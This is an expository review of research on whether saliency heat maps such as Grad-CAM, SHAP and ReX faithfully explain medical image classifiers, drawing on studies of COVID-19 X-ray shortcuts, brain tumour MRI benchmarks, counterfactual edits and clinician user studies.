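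| What the network relies on | Heat map on the tumour | Heat map elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| the tumour | the map is right | the map is wrong |
| something else | the map is wrong | the map is right |

Comparing a heat map with a doctor's outline of the tumour shows only whether the map covers the tumour. If it doesn't, either the map or the network could be at fault. If it does, the map and the network could both be sound or both be faulty.

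Even a faithful map that highlights the tumour doesn't show what the network recognised there. *MRxaI* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that treats eyeballs as signs of cancer, perhaps because eyeballs and tumours both have sharp changes in brightness. On a scan that shows a tumour but no eyes, a faithful map would cover the tumour and look reassuring.

### Odd-looking maps that exposed a fault

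In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a type of COVID-19 detector that other groups had reported to be very accurate. Like those groups, they took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source (408 images from publications and websites) and all other X-rays from another (112,120 images from the NIH). Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the disease. The detectors did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain.

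DeGrave and colleagues made heat maps with expected gradients, the method behind GradientSHAP. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they often marked the left-right markers and the edges of the image. The researchers then edited X-rays to test whether the network relied on such features. They swapped the markers between the X-rays of a COVID-19 patient and a person without the disease. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the healthy person and fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient. When they instead swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, no more than four swaps had a larger effect on either image. Moving the shoulders in a healthy person's X-ray to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the COVID-19 images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

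These numbers come from single examples, but they are direct evidence that the markers and shoulders affected the output. The maps suggested which regions to test, and editing those regions showed whether they mattered to the model's output. This is the strongest argument for using heat maps, and it doesn't require them to be very accurate. A map that leads to ten false suspicions and one true one is still useful if someone tests all eleven. The danger is that people may not run any tests when a map looks right.

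Such experiments are still needed even when a network has been tested at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back, about as well on outside images as on images from their own dataset. A shortcut based on either could therefore keep working at the new hospital.

In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM consistently marked medically relevant areas, often in the lower lungs. Finer gradient maps marked similar areas, but also monitor wires, tubes and written annotations. Someone who saw only the coarser Grad-CAM maps might not have suspected that the models used these features.

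### Agreement with radiologists

Saporta, Gui and colleagues made the best-known comparison between heat maps and radiologists in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). They tested seven methods on three types of network and ten medical findings, and trained 30 networks for each combination of method and network type, as the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported in *Solving the 'black box'*. Separate radiologists marked the findings to provide a human standard. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of this standard on findings that were small or had complex shapes. It agreed better with the radiologists when the network was more confident.

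Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used the same outlines to test two networks of their own. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of 520 findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a vision transformer. Points chosen by radiologists fell inside the outline for 88.8%.

In DenseNet-121, the brightest Grad-CAM cell is the one that adds most to the score. But each cell draws on an area larger than the 32-by-32-pixel square it covers, so the overlap doesn't show whether the network used evidence from inside the outline, outside it, or both.

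A map can agree fairly well with the outlines without containing any information about the network. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) compared eight methods with one fixed picture, the average of all the outlines in its training and validation data. It scored each map by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when the map ranks every pixel inside the outline above every pixel outside it.

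| Map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best of the eight methods | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average outline, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |

For pneumonia, the average outline beat every method except XRAI, which scores whole regions of the image rather than single pixels. For collapsed lungs, Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the average outline. Each disease tends to appear in the same places, so a map can score well just by marking those places.

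XRAI, the method that agreed best with the doctors, was also one of those that failed Arun and colleagues' test with random weights. Its maps depended too little on the network. Even after the researchers randomised all the network's weights, the maps stayed more similar to the originals than maps of different patients were to one another. Grad-CAM passed the test.

Arun and colleagues also trained the same type of network twice and compared the maps with SSIM, a similarity measure. Grad-CAM scored below their threshold of 0.5 for collapsed lungs and above it for pneumonia. A low score is hard to interpret because the two networks may rely on different parts of an image, in which case faithful maps should differ. Two networks that outlined collapsed lungs scored 0.976, but both were trained to produce the same outlines.

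The researchers recommend that anyone who wants to locate a disease train a network for that purpose. This is good advice, but the new network would not explain the decisions of a classifier already in use.

### Brain scans: a bad map or a bad network?

Blake and colleagues compared ReX with Grad-CAM and three black-box tools on brain scans from 110 patients. They used only the 1,252 images in which the network correctly detected a tumour. Each tool had to provide a set of pixels that was enough for the label "tumour". The researchers measured how well this set overlapped a radiologist's outline with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two areas' sizes. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Their main measure, the penalised Dice coefficient, averages this number with a score for how close the two areas' centres are and a score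 for how similar their sizes are.

| Method | Penalised Dice coefficient | Dice coefficient | Separate areas per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 0.55 | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.41 | 0.33 | 9.1 |
| SHAP | 0.33 | 0.27 | 12.0 |
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.10 | 2.6 |
| LIME | 0.28 | 0.16 | 2.4 |

Blake and colleagues conclude that ReX does at least as well as Grad-CAM and that most black-box tools are unsuitable for medical images. But the network's response to eyeballs shows that it was faulty. If the eyeballs contributed to a decision, a faithful map would highlight them and get a lower score as a result.

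The Dice coefficient also gives low scores to the small sets that ReX is supposed to find. If a tumour covers 1,000 pixels and a minimal set of 50 of them is enough for the label, that set scores only 2 × 50/(1,000 + 50), or about 0.10. A higher-scoring set may just contain more unnecessary pixels. The penalised version has the same fault, because part of it rewards sets for being as large as the outline.

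Some of the differences come from the settings and the final search. RISE's masks hid so little of the image that 77% of the masked copies kept the label, which left few label changes to learn from. ReX found its set of pixels by moving and resizing a box around the most responsible ones, which favours a single area. For SHAP, RISE and Grad-CAM, the researchers added the highest-ranked pixels wherever they were.

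The tools can give different explanations of the same network because they measure different things and because one image can have several sufficient sets. Using the same network for all of them therefore doesn't establish Blake and colleagues' claim that disagreements can only come from the tools.

*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (Asare, November 2026) shows that masking parts of an image can reveal what a model used, which comparing a heat map with an outline can't. The study tested six networks and had experts' outlines of the tumour for 165 test images, in which the tumour covered 1.6% of the picture on average. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map was inside the outline for 25.5% of the images with the best network and 0.6% with the worst, although the maps had passed a test with random weights. For three transformers,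 between 33% and 42% of the heat was in a border around the outer tenth of the image.

The maps made these transformers seem to rely heavily on the background. But when Asare masked the background, their accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. When he masked the brain instead, accuracy fell to between 26% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The bright borders were therefore probably a fault of the maps rather than of the networks.

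This experiment shows that the networks relied on the brain, but not that they relied on the tumour. Of the 165 outlined images, 159 had a near-copy in the training data or came from a patient who also appeared there, so the networks may have recognised some of these scans without using the tumour. A more direct test would compare the effect of masking only the tumour with that of masking only a healthy area of the same size.

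### Wrong diagnoses with plausible maps

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether an odd heat map could warn a doctor that a diagnosis is wrong. They trained their networks on NIH X-rays and examined 303,768 decisions by each network on images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how strongly each map focused on the chest by dividing the chest's share of the heat by its share of the image. For DenseNet-121, the typical value was between 1.55 and 1.67, whether the network was right or wrong to report a disease.

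In random pairs of one correct and one false report, the correct one had the more chest-centred Grad-CAM map 48% of the time at the NIH and 62% in Hanoi. Guessing would give 50%. The network gave the correct report the higher confidence score 65% of the time at the NIH and 69% in Hanoi.

Combining the two signals didn't help. Chapagai and colleagues could rule out a gain of more than about one percentage point at any site. In Hanoi, adding the map made the warning system for DenseNet-121 about two points worse, because chest-centred maps had been slightly more common among false reports at the NIH but were less common among them in Hanoi. LIME and SHAP maps showed a similar change between the hospitals, in smaller samples.

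This can happen even when the maps are faithful. A false alarm comes from something the network treats as strong evidence of disease, which is usually in the chest too. The measure is also crude because it ignores where in the chest the heat is. A radiologist might notice more, but the study did not include any human readers.

### Editing a healthy scan until the diagnosis changes

The September 2026 paper *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* uses ReX to make small edits that change a diagnosis. The method starts with an image that the classifier labels healthy and finds the most similar image labelled diseased, for which ReX has already found a set of pixels that explains the diagnosis. It places a small rectangle at the corresponding position in the healthy image, moves the pixel values inside it step by step towards those in the explanation, and runs the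 classifier after each step. If the diagnosis doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle.

The best version used complete explanations, which are both necessary and sufficient. Within fairly strict limits on how much the image could change, it succeeded for 85% of 560 brain scans and 67% of 277 skin images. Two methods based on image generators usually made much larger changes, but they succeeded more often on the skin images when the limits were looser.

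These edits leave most of the image visible, which avoids the main weakness of ReX's own tests. They also avoid using a second trained model, whose effects would be hard to separate from the classifier's. Each successful edit directly shows how the classifier responds to a changed scan.

However, the method copies pixel values but not their arrangement. If brightening a rectangle in a scan of a healthy brain is enough to change the classifier's output to "tumour", the classifier may be relying on brightness alone. The researchers want an audit to expose such faults, so they do not require the edited images to look medically realistic.

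The results are weaker evidence that ReX found the right pixels, because no control repeats the steps with values from a random part of the diseased image, or with its brightest values. Such edits might change the diagnosis just as often. Even a successful edit shows what would make the classifier report a tumour, not what it used when it correctly reported a different tumour.

### Maps presented as proof

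Medical researchers often use heat maps without such experiments. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found that 47 of 127 studies used an explanation method, 31 of them Grad-CAM. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review of 14 studies, found that five judged their explanations only by whether they looked plausible. None tested how the explanations affected the people reading the scans.

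Some papers use heat maps as evidence of how a model reasons. Park and Kim (2024), in *Explainability of Deep Neural Networks for Brain Tumor Detection*, conclude from LIME and SHAP that better models "visualize tumors more effectively". Ahad, Song and Li (2026), in *BrainFusionNet*, add SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM to a tumour classifier to understand how it makes decisions.

*“KAIZEN” method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* cites DeGrave and colleagues' warning that tests on outside data are not enough, then reports verifying its model's interpretability by generating saliency maps. DeGrave and colleagues also used maps, but their strongest evidence came from editing the X-rays.

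Asking experts to rate the maps doesn't solve the problem. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians gave 100 Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays an average of 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility. All 100 came from correct diagnoses, so the rating can't show whether maps of wrong diagnoses would have looked less plausible. The reviewers also saw signs in 9% of the maps that the network was focusing on artefacts. Those maps would have been good candidates for an experiment like the one by DeGrave and colleagues.

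### Do heat maps help people?

Even an imperfect map could be useful if it helped people predict a classifier's output or notice its mistakes. In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked people to judge whether a classifier's labels were correct. Heat maps, including Grad-CAM, helped them no more than similar training images did. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people with heat maps did worse than the classifier alone.

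In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022), participants studied a classifier's labels and heat maps for some images, then predicted its labels for new ones. The heat maps helped them predict the labels of a classifier that told huskies from wolves partly by the background, but didn't help on a harder task based on ImageNet. Heat maps can therefore help people notice a shortcut, at least a simple one.

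The medical evidence is mixed. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which explanations did not offset the harm a systematically biased model did to clinicians' decisions. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which heat maps gave clinicians no benefit beyond the model's prediction. They add that eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly, although its maps can look convincing even for a network with random weights.

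In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. With the maps, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and they read about 25% faster, but practice or seeing the images a second time could explain part of the gain. The brightest point of the map was inside the radiologists' outline of the tumour 91% of the time, so the study shows little about whether a radiologist would notice when the network was wrong.

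A better design would include some uninformative maps. If readers do as well with random maps as with real ones, the content of the maps isn't what helps them. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) mixed 10 random maps and 10 maps drawn from the true outlines with 140 real ones, but three readers and 10 random maps are too few to detect a small difference.

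The trial of SHAP with fraud analysts and other reviewers found no improvement in their decisions, but it used tables rather than images.

No study seems to have tested ReX's pixel sets with users. Chockler and colleagues concede that such small sets may mean little to a person. Blake and colleagues planned to compare their scores with clinicians' judgements, and the researchers who built the medical counterfactuals left testing whether clinicians find them useful to future work. A good test would be to show people a ReX set and ask them to predict the classifier's label after a specific edit, such as covering those pixels in the original scan. Running the classifier on the edited scan would show who was right.
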